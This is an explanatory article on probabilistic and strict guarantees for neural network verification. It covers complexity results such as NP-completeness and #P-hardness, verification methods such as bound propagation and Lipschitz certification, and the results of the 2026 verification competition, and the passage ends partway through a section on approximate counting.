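# Probabilistic guarantees for neural networks: what they mean and when they can be computed

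## What can be guaranteed, and where probability enters

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Engineers use neural networks in aircraft collision avoidance, driving software and medical image analysis, where a wrong output can injure someone. Testing shows how a network behaves on the tested inputs but gives no assurance about others. Since about 2013, researchers have known that changes invisible to a person can change an image classifier's answer. The field of neural network verification looks for mathematical proofs about how a network behaves, including on inputs that nobody has tested.

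A probabilistic guarantee, or soft guarantee, is a proved or statistically certified bound on the probability that a network violates a stated requirement. It is weaker than a proof that covers every input, but such proofs are computationally intractable in the worst case, so many researchers bound the probability of a violation instead. A phrase like "99.9% safe" can therefore refer to several different claims.

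### Strict and probabilistic guarantees

Suppose a small network in a car takes two numbers, the distance to an obstacle in metres and the speed of approach in metres per second, and returns either "brake" or "coast". Let x be the pair of numbers and f(x) the network's decision. The engineers want the car to brake for every input in the region with distances from 10 to 20 metres and speeds from 10 to 20 metres per second. A property, or specification, is a checkable condition that a network's output must meet on a given input. Here the property is f(x) = "brake".

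Suppose the network has one flaw and returns "coast" at distances between 19.5 and 20 metres and speeds between 10 and 10.2 metres per second. On a plot of distance and speed, the flaw is a rectangle with area 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is 0.1% of the region's area of 100.

A strict guarantee is a proof that the property holds on every input in a stated region. For this network the strict claim is false, so no correct method can prove it. A probabilistic guarantee also needs a distribution, which specifies how likely each input is. The violation probability p is the probability that the property fails on an input drawn from that distribution. If all points of the square are equally likely, p is 0.1%. The guarantee takes the form p ≤ ε, where the tolerance ε is the largest violation probability allowed. With ε = 1% the claim is true, but this result applies only to that distribution. On a road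 where a tenth of all encounters fall into the flawed corner, the same network has p = 10%.

Some requirements make sense only for a distribution of inputs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) gives the example of a network that screens job applicants and must satisfy demographic parity. This fairness rule requires the rate of "yes" among disadvantaged applicants to be at least, say, 0.8 times the rate among advantaged ones. No single applicant can violate the rule, so it can only be verified in terms of probabilities.

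Much of the literature concerns local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an input x if its decision stays the same, f(x′) = f(x), for every input x′ within distance r of x. The distance r is called the perturbation radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that local robustness makes a prediction stable, but not necessarily correct. For example, the braking network wrongly returns "coast" at 19.75 metres and 10.1 metres per second, and it still returns "coast" if each number shifts by up to 0.1.

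### Sound verifiers, bounds and estimates

A verifier is a program that tries to establish whether a property holds. It is sound if it never certifies something false, and complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. Many verifiers are sound but incomplete. Interval arithmetic, which Boetius and colleagues use as their illustration, takes a range for each input and computes, layer by layer, a range that is guaranteed to contain the output. For the braking network, it can bound the score for "brake" minus the score for "coast". If the resulting range over some region is 0.2 to 5, the network brakes everywhere in that region. If it is −0.3 to 5, there is no verdict, because the region may contain a violation or the range may be too wide. Splitting the region into smaller pieces and repeating the calculation tightens the ranges, which is how verifiers of this type become complete.

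Robustness certificates for classifiers have the same asymmetry. Under the definition in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), a positive result means that no change within the radius alters the prediction, but a negative result does not mean that such a change exists.

Interval arithmetic is a white-box method because it uses the network's weights, whereas a black-box method only runs the network on inputs. For example, one could draw 1,000 random points from the square and count how often the braking network coasts. The count would be zero in about 37% of such trials, and the natural estimate, p = 0, would then be wrong. An estimate has no proof behind it, while a bound is proven to hold, either certainly or with a stated confidence. A count of zero does support a bound. A network with p above 0.46% would produce that count less than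 1% of the time, so one may report p ≤ 0.46% with 99% confidence. Boetius and colleagues call verifiers that give such statistical bounds "probably sound", and they prefer bounds that hold with certainty for critical uses such as medicine and flight.

Even a guarantee that holds with certainty applies only to a mathematical model of the network. Computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the precision and the order of operations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the precision or order of operations in use and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on such networks, including verifiers whose soundness proofs are correct for exact arithmetic. An adversary has to build such a network on purpose, but a buyer who receives a network from a stranger cannot rule that out.

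### Five places for probability

The sentence "the network is robust with confidence 1−ε" could mean that a share 1−ε of inputs are safe, that a share 1−ε of small changes to one input are harmless, or that the network is robust without exception and the test that established this errs with probability ε. The sentence is unambiguous only if it states what is random. There are five main possibilities, and each lets the guarantee be stated exactly.

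| What is random | An exact claim |
|---|---|
| The input | For a distance and speed drawn uniformly from the square, the probability that the network coasts is at most 1%. |
| The change to a fixed input | At 15 metres and 15 metres per second, at least 99% of random sensor errors of up to 0.1 leave the decision unchanged. |
| The model's own output | For this one prompt, the probability that the language model writes a harmful answer is at most 1%. |
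| The verifier's samples | Each time the procedure runs on fresh samples, it reports a correct bound with probability at least 99%. |
| The weights, or the facts about the world | For weights drawn from the distribution that training produced, the probability that the network brakes on the whole square is at least 99%. |

Probabilistic robustness means that a network's decision on a fixed input stays the same for all but a fraction ε of randomly drawn changes to that input. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines the underlying quantity as the probability that f(x′) = f(x) when x′ is a random variation of x within the radius. This kind of guarantee suits sensor noise and other accidental changes but not attacks, because an attacker does not draw changes at random and needs only one that alters the decision.

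"Probabilistic robustness" has had other meanings. In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) proposed that a network be robust "with at least (1−ε) probability" over random pairs of inputs. Among pairs drawn from the input distribution that lie within r of each other, a share of at least 1−ε must have outputs that differ by at most k times the distance between the inputs. In *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024), the network itself is random, because a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. "Probabilistic robustness" there is the probability of drawing weights for which every input in the region is safe.

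Language models add randomness of their own, because they compute a probability for each possible next word fragment and then draw one. The same prompt can therefore lead to a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) fixes the prompt and bounds the probability of a harmful answer to it. The paper contrasts this with earlier work that drew prompts from datasets and reported estimates without guarantees. The two quantities can differ greatly. A model that almost never gives a harmful answer to a random prompt may answer a particular prompt harmfully half of the time, and a malicious user will look for that prompt.

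Uncertainty about the world in which a system acts is the hardest to quantify. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare it to a committee whose members hold rival theories, one of them correct. Averaging the members' forecasts of harm fails if the correct member is in the minority. The highest forecast is always an upper bound, but often a very pessimistic one, so they weight each theory by how plausible the data make it. Their bounds on the probability of harm hold only with some probability and require the true theory to have started with a nonzero weight, which nobody can check by drawing more samples from the network.

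### Why tolerance and confidence must stay apart

A typical statistical guarantee contains two probabilities: "99.9% of inputs are safe, and the procedure behind this figure is right 99% of the time." Here ε is 0.1% and δ is 1%, where the confidence 1−δ is the probability, over the verifier's random samples, that the procedure yields a correct bound. Written out, the guarantee is

P_samples( p ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

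The inner quantity p concerns the network and its future inputs, while the outer probability concerns the verifier's luck in sampling. Drawing more samples can reduce δ to one in a million, but the braking network will still coast on 0.1% of the square. An unlucky sample can make the bound wrong for every car that carries the network, so δ is not the fraction of cars for which the bound is wrong. Merging the two numbers into "98.9% safe" would describe neither risk.

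In published results, the probability that a network has a property is easily confused with the confidence that the verifier's answer is correct. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the same figure for both, verifying with confidence 0.999 that a small network's output stays inside a given disc with probability 0.999. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses the symbol 1−δ for both quantities. The experiments in *BaB-prob* (2025) are easier to read. They require the network to keep its margin with probability at least 0.95 under random noise around a fixed input, and the confidence in nearly all the verdicts exceeds 1 − 10⁻⁴.

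The distinction matters even more when the random samples also shape the system. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique popular in robotics and control, uses a held-out calibration sample to set a threshold, such as a safety margin. Its usual guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over both the calibration sample and the next input. If 100 manufacturers each calibrate a detector on their own data, a marginal error rate of 1% could mean that every detector fails 1% of the time, or that 99 detectors never fail and one always does.

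In practice, the success rate varies less than that from one calibration sample to the next. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) gives its distribution, which has a standard deviation of about two percentage points with 99 calibration points and a target of 95%. A car leaves the factory with one calibration set, which is why *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) drops the marginal guarantee and states a success rate and a confidence separately.

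Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, found three papers from 2024 in which specialists misread conformal guarantees as bounds on the probability that a controlled system becomes unsafe. Conformal prediction guarantees only that a predicted set of outcomes will usually contain the next outcome. The set {safe, unsafe} always contains it, so a procedure can reach its promised confidence by returning that uninformative set often enough.

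### Most inputs, or most perturbations

A claim about both inputs and changes to them can also be ambiguous. It could mean "for most inputs, all perturbations are harmless" or "for all inputs, most perturbations are harmless". For the braking network, a perturbation is a sensor error of up to 0.1 in each number, and it is harmless if the network still brakes. We assume that the network has no flaws just outside the square.

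A perturbation can put an input in the flawed corner only if the input starts in the corner or within 0.1 of it, a region of area 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. All perturbations are therefore harmless for 99.82% of inputs. But no perturbation is harmless for an input in the middle of the corner, so it is false that, for every input, most perturbations are harmless.

Suppose a second network has the same violation probability, but its failures are scattered. If the plane is divided into cells of 0.2 by 0.2, this network coasts on one speck in each cell, filling 0.1% of it. The possible sensor errors around any input cover an area the size of one cell, so at every input 99.9% of them are harmless and the rest cause a failure. Someone who could choose the sensor error could therefore make this network fail at any input, but could make the first one fail in only 0.18% of situations. Against random noise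 the second network does better, because it has no input where failure is especially likely, while the first fails every time in one recognisable situation. If the input and the error are both random, each network brakes about 99.9% of the time, so an average over both draws does not distinguish them.

Research has gone in both directions. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, train networks to be robust "to most rather than to all perturbations". Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, still require robustness to all perturbations, but not at every input. They sample inputs and run a local robustness verifier on each one.

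Zargarbashi and colleagues also let the guarantee fail for some inputs, which can save computation. On ImageNet photographs, randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, needs 1,950 runs of the network to certify one prediction, and it certifies 70% of images. Their method needs one run for the certification step and certifies 56%. However, it may approve up to 5% of inputs, on average over calibration sets, even though a perturbation has flipped the prediction.

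Practical guarantees often relax every requirement at once. Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees* that the usual score for probabilistic robustness is a probability of a probability of a probability. For each input, a statistical test must establish that the share of changes that cause an error is below a tolerance, and the score is the share of inputs that pass. Each layer adds a threshold that must be justified. Mu and Lim add that researchers have never agreed on which of the competing quantities to call "robustness", so changing the definition can reverse the ranking of two networks.

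## Why guarantees over every input are usually intractable

To prove a strict guarantee, a verifier must rule out violations at infinitely many points. Whether it can do so in reasonable time depends on how the work grows with the size of the problem. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as the square or the cube. Exponential growth is much faster. For example, if each additional variable doubles the work, a problem with 100 variables takes about 10³⁰ steps.

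A logic puzzle called 3-SAT is the standard benchmark for intractability. It uses a formula whose variables can be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins three literals with "or", and the formula joins the clauses with "and". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. A proposed assignment is quick to check, but k variables have 2ᵏ assignments, and every known algorithm takes exponential time on some formulas.

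NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a short piece of evidence makes a "yes" easy to check. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so we can show that verification is this hard by translating 3-SAT formulas into questions about networks.

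### From a formula to a network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave such a translation in *Reluplex*. Their networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z): a positive number passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes 0. Take the formula

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c).

The network has inputs a, b and c, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The literal "a" is the input itself, and "not a" is 1 − a. Each clause becomes one ReLU:

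y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

y₂ = 1 − ReLU(1 − ((1 − a) + (1 − b) + c))

If at least one literal in a clause is true, the literals add up to 1 or more, so the ReLU returns 0 and the clause has the value 1. If none is true, the ReLU returns 1 and the clause has the value 0. A clause with three true literals therefore counts no more than a clause with one. The conjunction is the sum y = y₁ + y₂, which equals 2 exactly when both clauses hold. For example, y is 2 when a = 1 and b = c = 0. When a = b = 1 and c = 0, the second clause fails and y is 1.

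The property "y is never 2" holds on every input exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. Translating the formula into the network takes little time because the network is hardly larger than the formula, so a fast verifier would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

The argument has a gap, because the inputs of a network can take any value between 0 and 1. If every input is ½, every literal is also ½, negated or not. Each clause then adds up to 1.5 and counts as satisfied, so every formula would appear to have a solution. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs with an extra test on each input x. For a very small number s, they required ReLU(s − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + s) to lie between 0 and s. Sälzer and Lange (2021) showed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that this test excludes nothing, since every x from 0 to 1 passes it. They instead required

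ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ = 0,

which is true at x = 0 and x = 1 and nowhere in between. Katz and colleagues published a different repair in an extended version of their paper.

Sälzer and Lange also corrected the proof that the problem belongs to NP. The original proof used the violating input as evidence, but an input consists of real numbers, and the proof didn't limit how many digits they might need. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active (they pass their input through) and which are inactive (they return 0). Given this list, the whole network is linear, and linear programming can find a violating input that matches the list in polynomial time if one exists. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, because every list can be checked, but n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ lists. A strict guarantee needs evidence that no violation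 exists, and nobody knows of any that is comparably short.

The problem remains NP-complete for very simple networks. Sälzer and Lange needed only one hidden layer, one output and specifications that limit each number separately. For the formula above, their network computes

y = |a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c)) − ReLU(1 − ((1 − a) + (1 − b) + c)),

where each absolute value takes two ReLUs. The first three terms add up to 3/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and every unsatisfied clause subtracts something. The output therefore reaches 3/2 exactly when the formula has a solution. The violating inputs are isolated corners of a cube, and a uniformly random input would hit one with probability zero, so the strict question can be hard even where the violation probability is nil. Verification also stays hard if all weights come from a set of three values: zero, one positive number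 and one negative number. Sälzer and Lange concluded that researchers are unlikely to find a practically relevant class of networks that always allows verification in polynomial time.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Verifiers deal with this in two ways, and the best tools combine them. The first is bound propagation, whose simplest form is interval arithmetic. Interval arithmetic takes little more time than running the network, but the ranges it computes can be much too wide.

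The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0. For x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic finds that each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, then subtracts the ranges as if the two terms were unrelated. This gives a range from 0 − 1 to 1 − 0, or −1 to 1. Real networks contain many related terms like these, because each unit feeds several units in the next layer. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) describe a network with two inputs and four ReLUs. Its output ranges from −33 to 18.89, but interval arithmetic gives −56 to 32. Interval arithmetic therefore could not prove that the output stays below 25, even though it does.

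Linear bound propagation gives tighter bounds because it encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, which preserve some of the dependence on the input. If a ReLU's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line runs from 0 at z = l to u at z = u, and the lower line is αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, the upper line is (x + 1)/2. With α = ½, the difference f(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = ½ and, by the same reasoning, at least −½. This halves the error, and no other value of α gives tighter bounds.

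The second approach, branch and bound, removes the remaining error by splitting the problem. Both ReLUs return 0 for x ≤ 0 and x for x ≥ 0, so linear bounds are exact on each half. (Interval arithmetic would still give −1 to 1 on the right half, since it keeps only the range of x.) A branch-and-bound verifier first computes bounds. If they are inconclusive, it splits the input region or separates the two states of a ReLU, then repeats the process on each piece. It stops when it has proved the property on every piece or found a violation. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear on each piece, and linear programming can determine whether the property holds there. The method is therefore complete, but in the worst case n undecided ReLUs lead to 2ⁿ pieces.

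Most of the experiments by Katz and colleagues did not reach the worst case. They verified small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs and therefore about 10⁹⁰ possible patterns. Their program proved one property for 41 of 45 networks after 1.5 million splits and about four and a half days of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. The deepest chain of nested splits was 47 on average, far below 300. Larger regions took much longer. For one input, proving local robustness took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

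Verifiers that never split save this time but fail to certify some robust inputs. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) tested a network on the MNIST handwritten digits. A slow incomplete verifier certified 22% of the images in 156 minutes. When they ran a faster one first and used the slow one only on the remaining images, they certified 36% in 72 minutes. At most 48% of the images could have been robust, so up to 12% were robust but not certified.

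### What verifiers achieve in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares verifiers on the same problems every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 sets of problems in the regular track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the regular track grew to 24 sets with 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property for 1,982 and finding violations in 1,182. A Stony Brook University team came second with 3,108, using a verifier it had created in two months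 with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The smallest networks had about 100 parameters (adjustable numbers) and the largest had 138 million. A few of the problem sets show the variety:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Problems | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The controller is stable in a given region | 80 | about 30 seconds |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A region containing variants of a sentence has one class | 1,080 | 20 seconds |
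| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing every pixel by up to 1/255 of its range leaves the class unchanged | 200 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes leave the class unchanged | 200 | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all pixels leave the class unchanged | 18 | 20 minutes |

Other problems involve checking whether a database component's predictions stay within an error limit, whether a power grid satisfies its physical constraints, or whether an estimate rises when an input rises.

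The 94% is weak evidence about large networks. Nearly a third of the problems concern the sentence classifiers, and only 18 concern VGG-16. The vision transformers have two or three layers, while large language models, also transformers, have billions of parameters. But some of the sets are harder than a random sample would be. The CIFAR-100 set, for example, excludes every image that plain linear bounds could verify.

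The results also indicate how much branch and bound contributes. One entrant, SuperSimple, searches for violations and then applies linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 violations, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs, about a quarter of the winner's total. Part of this gap may be due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

### Networks that are easy to verify

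NP-completeness concerns the hardest instances among all possible networks, but engineers can choose to train networks that are easier to verify. Certified training optimizes a network for tight bounds as well as correct answers. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier reached a verdict on 95% of the 60,000 problems.

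The loss of accuracy is considerable. Ordinary networks correctly classify more than 95% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One of Kaulen's networks, trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255, was correct on 83.5% of the images and both correct and certifiably robust on 66.0%. The corresponding network for changes of up to 8/255 was correct on 57.2% and both correct and certifiably robust on 35.5%.

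Even these networks can be too hard for a complete verifier. A wider version of the first network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but α,β-CROWN certified only 60.3% of the images. It timed out on 14.3%, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. Depending on how many of the timed-out images are robust, the narrower network is robust and correct on 66% to 73% of the images and the wider one on 60% to 75%, so these results don't show which network is more robust.

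Another approach avoids the search altogether. A function is L-Lipschitz if a change of size d in its input never changes its output by more than L × d. In their tutorial of October 2026, Brau and colleagues explain how to build classifiers with a known L and read a guarantee off a single run. The classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Let the margin be the gap between the two highest scores. If distances are ordinary straight-line distances, no change smaller than

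margin / (L√2)

can alter the decision. The factor √2 appears because the change may raise one score while lowering the other. With L = 1 and top scores of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, the guaranteed radius is 0.4/√2, or about 0.28.

Standard networks without attention layers are also Lipschitz, but their constant L is unknown and usually large. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper limit on L, but this limit is useless for most trained networks. For example, ten layers that each stretch distances by a factor of up to 3 give a limit of 59,049. Designers therefore keep the constant of every layer at 1. They can do this with orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. A penalty during training can push the weights towards such matrices, but does not guarantee orthogonality. Alternatively, a formula can turn any set of trainable numbers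 into an orthogonal matrix, or the training algorithm can move only from one orthogonal matrix to another.

Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary network with a 1-Lipschitz network on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but this fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. The 1-Lipschitz network's classification was guaranteed to stay the same within a distance of about 0.24.

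This does not contradict the NP-completeness result, because the Lipschitz certificate is incomplete. A small margin yields a small radius even if the nearest violation is far away. Training therefore has to enlarge the margins, and settings that favour large radii reduce accuracy on unchanged images. This loss does not seem to be inherent in the layers, since suitable 1-Lipschitz networks with one output can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. On CIFAR-10, doubling the training set adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy. For comparison, the best network trained to withstand known attacks keeps 74% accuracy under them, but without any proof that a better attack would fail.

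Transformers are harder to certify because their attention layers multiply the input by quantities that depend on the input, so there is no upper limit on how fast the output can change. Researchers have designed Lipschitz substitutes for attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design for images.

### Rounding errors

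Szász and colleagues showed that an adversary can design networks that exploit rounding to defeat verifiers, but ordinary implementation errors can also invalidate a guarantee. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers who formally verified a certifier for Lipschitz networks found exploitable flaws in an earlier implementation. That implementation had certified a model as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test images, but attacks within the stated radius succeeded on more than 1.58% of them.

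The estimate of L is a frequent source of error. The usual algorithm, the power method, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the estimate too small and the guaranteed radius too large. With an algorithm that approaches L from above, such as Gram iteration, stopping early makes the radius too small, but the guarantee still holds.

Rounding affects complete verifiers as well. Earlier editions of the competition accepted a violation that met the stated limits only approximately, so one tool could prove a property while another "violated" it with an input slightly outside the region, and the rules could count both answers as correct. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues required the input to lie exactly within the region. If the output misses its limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns points, but its answer does not count as evidence against a tool that proved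 the property. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the reference program that checks violations also rounds.

The competition's organisers also use the 3-SAT translation to look for bugs in verifiers. One problem set has 100 networks built from random formulas with up to 100 variables. The organisers know which half of the formulas have a solution, so they can tell when a verifier is wrong. Across the regular track, the winner gave one answer that was incorrect or lacked the required evidence, and the fourth-place tool gave 94. A longer-term goal of the competition is for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

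### Undecidability

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm solves every instance, however long it runs. Rice's theorem shows that checking any property of what a program computes is undecidable, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) applies the theorem to Turing-complete AI systems, which can carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory. Such a system could simulate any program and give a harmful answer if and only if that program stops. A verifier that could always determine whether such a system gives harmful answers would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved undecidable in 1936.

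Deployed language models calculate with limited precision and have a fixed context window, the maximum length of text they can process. Agarwal notes that they are therefore not Turing-complete in the sense Rice's theorem requires, and that NP-hardness is the relevant obstacle for them. A verifier could in principle try all of their finitely many inputs, but 100,000 possible word fragments and a window of 1,000 fragments would give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs. Rice's theorem could apply to a model with unlimited external memory and running time. Even then, it rules out only a method that works for every system, and a proof about a particular system may still exist.

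Agarwal's second argument applies only to black-box methods, although the paper presents it as more general. Agarwal argues that a sound verifier with polynomial running time must reject some acceptable systems because it can examine only finitely many inputs. For example, suppose a system answers 1 whenever its input exceeds a threshold θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier that has tried no input between 0.04 and 0.06 cannot distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06. However, a white-box verifier can read θ directly, since it is the system's only weight.

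## How far a probabilistic question is easier

A probabilistic guarantee is weaker than a strict one because it allows a few violations. Whether that makes it easier to compute depends on how precisely the verifier must know the violation probability p. Computing p exactly is at least as hard as strict verification and probably much harder. Estimating p to within one percentage point takes a few tens of thousands of runs of the network, whatever its size. Deciding whether p exceeds a sharp threshold and estimating p to within a constant factor lie between these extremes.

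### Exact probabilities

Consider a network whose k inputs are each 0 or 1, with all 2ᵏ combinations equally likely. The violation probability p is then the number of violating inputs divided by 2ᵏ, so computing p exactly amounts to counting those inputs. For example, a network can encode the formula (a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c) by giving the output y = 2 exactly when the formula is true. Six of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, all except a = b = c = 0 and a = b = 1 with c = 0. The property "y is never 2" therefore has p = 6/8. A fast program for computing p could count the solutions of any formula in the same way.

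Theorists call the class of such counting problems #P ("sharp P"). For every problem in NP, #P contains the problem of counting the pieces of evidence instead of deciding whether one exists. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for everything in #P. Such an algorithm would also solve every problem in NP quickly, since a count shows whether the number is zero. Toda proved that it would do the same for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP to questions such as "is there a setting that is safe under every disturbance?" The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains this result in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

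*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) proved that computing p exactly is #P-hard even for binarised networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1 and whose units have only two possible outputs. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proved the same for ordinary networks whose inputs have a limited number of digits. This proof needs a translation that pairs each solution of a formula with exactly one violating input. The test by Sälzer and Lange provides this, unlike the original test by Katz and colleagues.

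Continuous inputs don't make the task easier. A random point in a cube hits a corner with probability zero, but a few extra ReLUs can round each input, sending almost everything below ½ to 0 and almost everything above ½ to 1. Each solution then corresponds to one of 2ᵏ equal subcubes. The rounding fails only in a thin layer around ½, and steep enough weights keep that layer's volume to at most a quarter of a subcube's. Rounding p × 2ᵏ to the nearest whole number therefore gives the number of solutions.

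An exact probability can be hard to compute even when the strict question is trivial. Making all three literals of one clause false violates the property "y is always 2", so a violation is easy to find. But computing the probability of a violation is #P-hard, because that probability is 1 minus the share of assignments that satisfy the formula.

Marzari and colleagues also give an algorithm for the exact count. It uses a complete verifier to check whether a region contains both inputs that violate the property and inputs that don't. If it does, the algorithm halves the region and repeats the check on each half. Every final piece is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and the unsafe pieces' shares of the input space add up to p. On a toy network with two inputs, each given to two decimal places, the algorithm counted 8,951 violations among 10,201 points, or 87.7%. However, each verifier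 query is an NP-complete problem and the number of pieces can grow exponentially, so the algorithm is impractical for even moderately large networks.

These hardness results rest on unproved assumptions. Whether P equals NP was still open in early December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), and nobody knows whether #P problems can be solved in polynomial time. But AI systems have changed the related theory. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least 2ᶜᵏ for some constant c > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm also counts the solutions, and that the exponent in its running time grows slightly more slowly than k. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another counting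 algorithm that refutes the hypothesis.

OpenAI's algorithm has no practical effect on verification. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In the opposite direction, Anthropic proved in November that no method that only adds and multiplies can compute the permanent in polynomially many steps. The permanent is a #P-hard sum of products of entries in a table of numbers. Ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply, so they might still solve counting problems quickly.

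### A sharp threshold

A guarantee requires only a proof that p ≤ ε, not the exact value of p. But if the verifier must answer correctly on both sides of the threshold, deciding whether p ≤ ε is hardly easier than computing p. Suppose a program can decide whether p exceeds t for any t. With 20 binary inputs, the number of violations lies between 0 and 1,048,576, and repeated halving finds it in 21 calls to the program. In general, k binary inputs take k + 1 calls, so a fast threshold test would also give a fast way to count violations exactly.

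The corresponding complexity class is PP, for probabilistic polynomial time. It contains the yes-or-no problems that some fast randomised algorithm answers correctly more than half the time, by however small a margin. A standard example is deciding whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula whose clauses can be any length. This problem is PP-complete, and a network can represent each clause with one ReLU, so the threshold question for networks is PP-hard.

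Such randomised algorithms are useless in practice because the margin is so small. With 100 binary inputs, a single violation can raise p from 50% by about 10⁻³⁰, and detecting that difference by sampling would take around 10⁶⁰ samples.

### Within a constant factor

Approximating p to within any constant factor is NP-hard, even though an engineer may accept an answer that is wrong by a factor of two or ten. Such an estimate must be zero when p is zero and positive when p is positive, so it reveals whether a violation exists, which is NP-hard to determine. Baluta and colleagues note that a fast randomised approximation scheme would imply NP = RP. RP is the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve while erring only when the true answer is "yes", and few theorists believe that it contains all of NP.

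The difficulty comes entirely from very small probabilities. For the property "y is always 2", a single clause with three different variables fails on an eighth of the assignments, so the probability p that the property fails is at least 1/8. Random sampling can quickly estimate a probability that large to within a factor of two.

Approximate counting can handle very small p by combining a solver for NP problems with a technique called hashing. Suppose a network has 100 binary inputs and a million violations, so that p is about 8 × 10⁻²⁵. Random sampling would almost certainly never find one. The algorithm picks a random subset of the inputs and tosses a coin to decide whether their sum must be even or odd. Each violation meets this condition with probability ½. After 15 such conditions, about 31 violations remain on average. The solver lists them, and multiplying their number by 2¹⁵ gives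 an estimate of the total number of violations.

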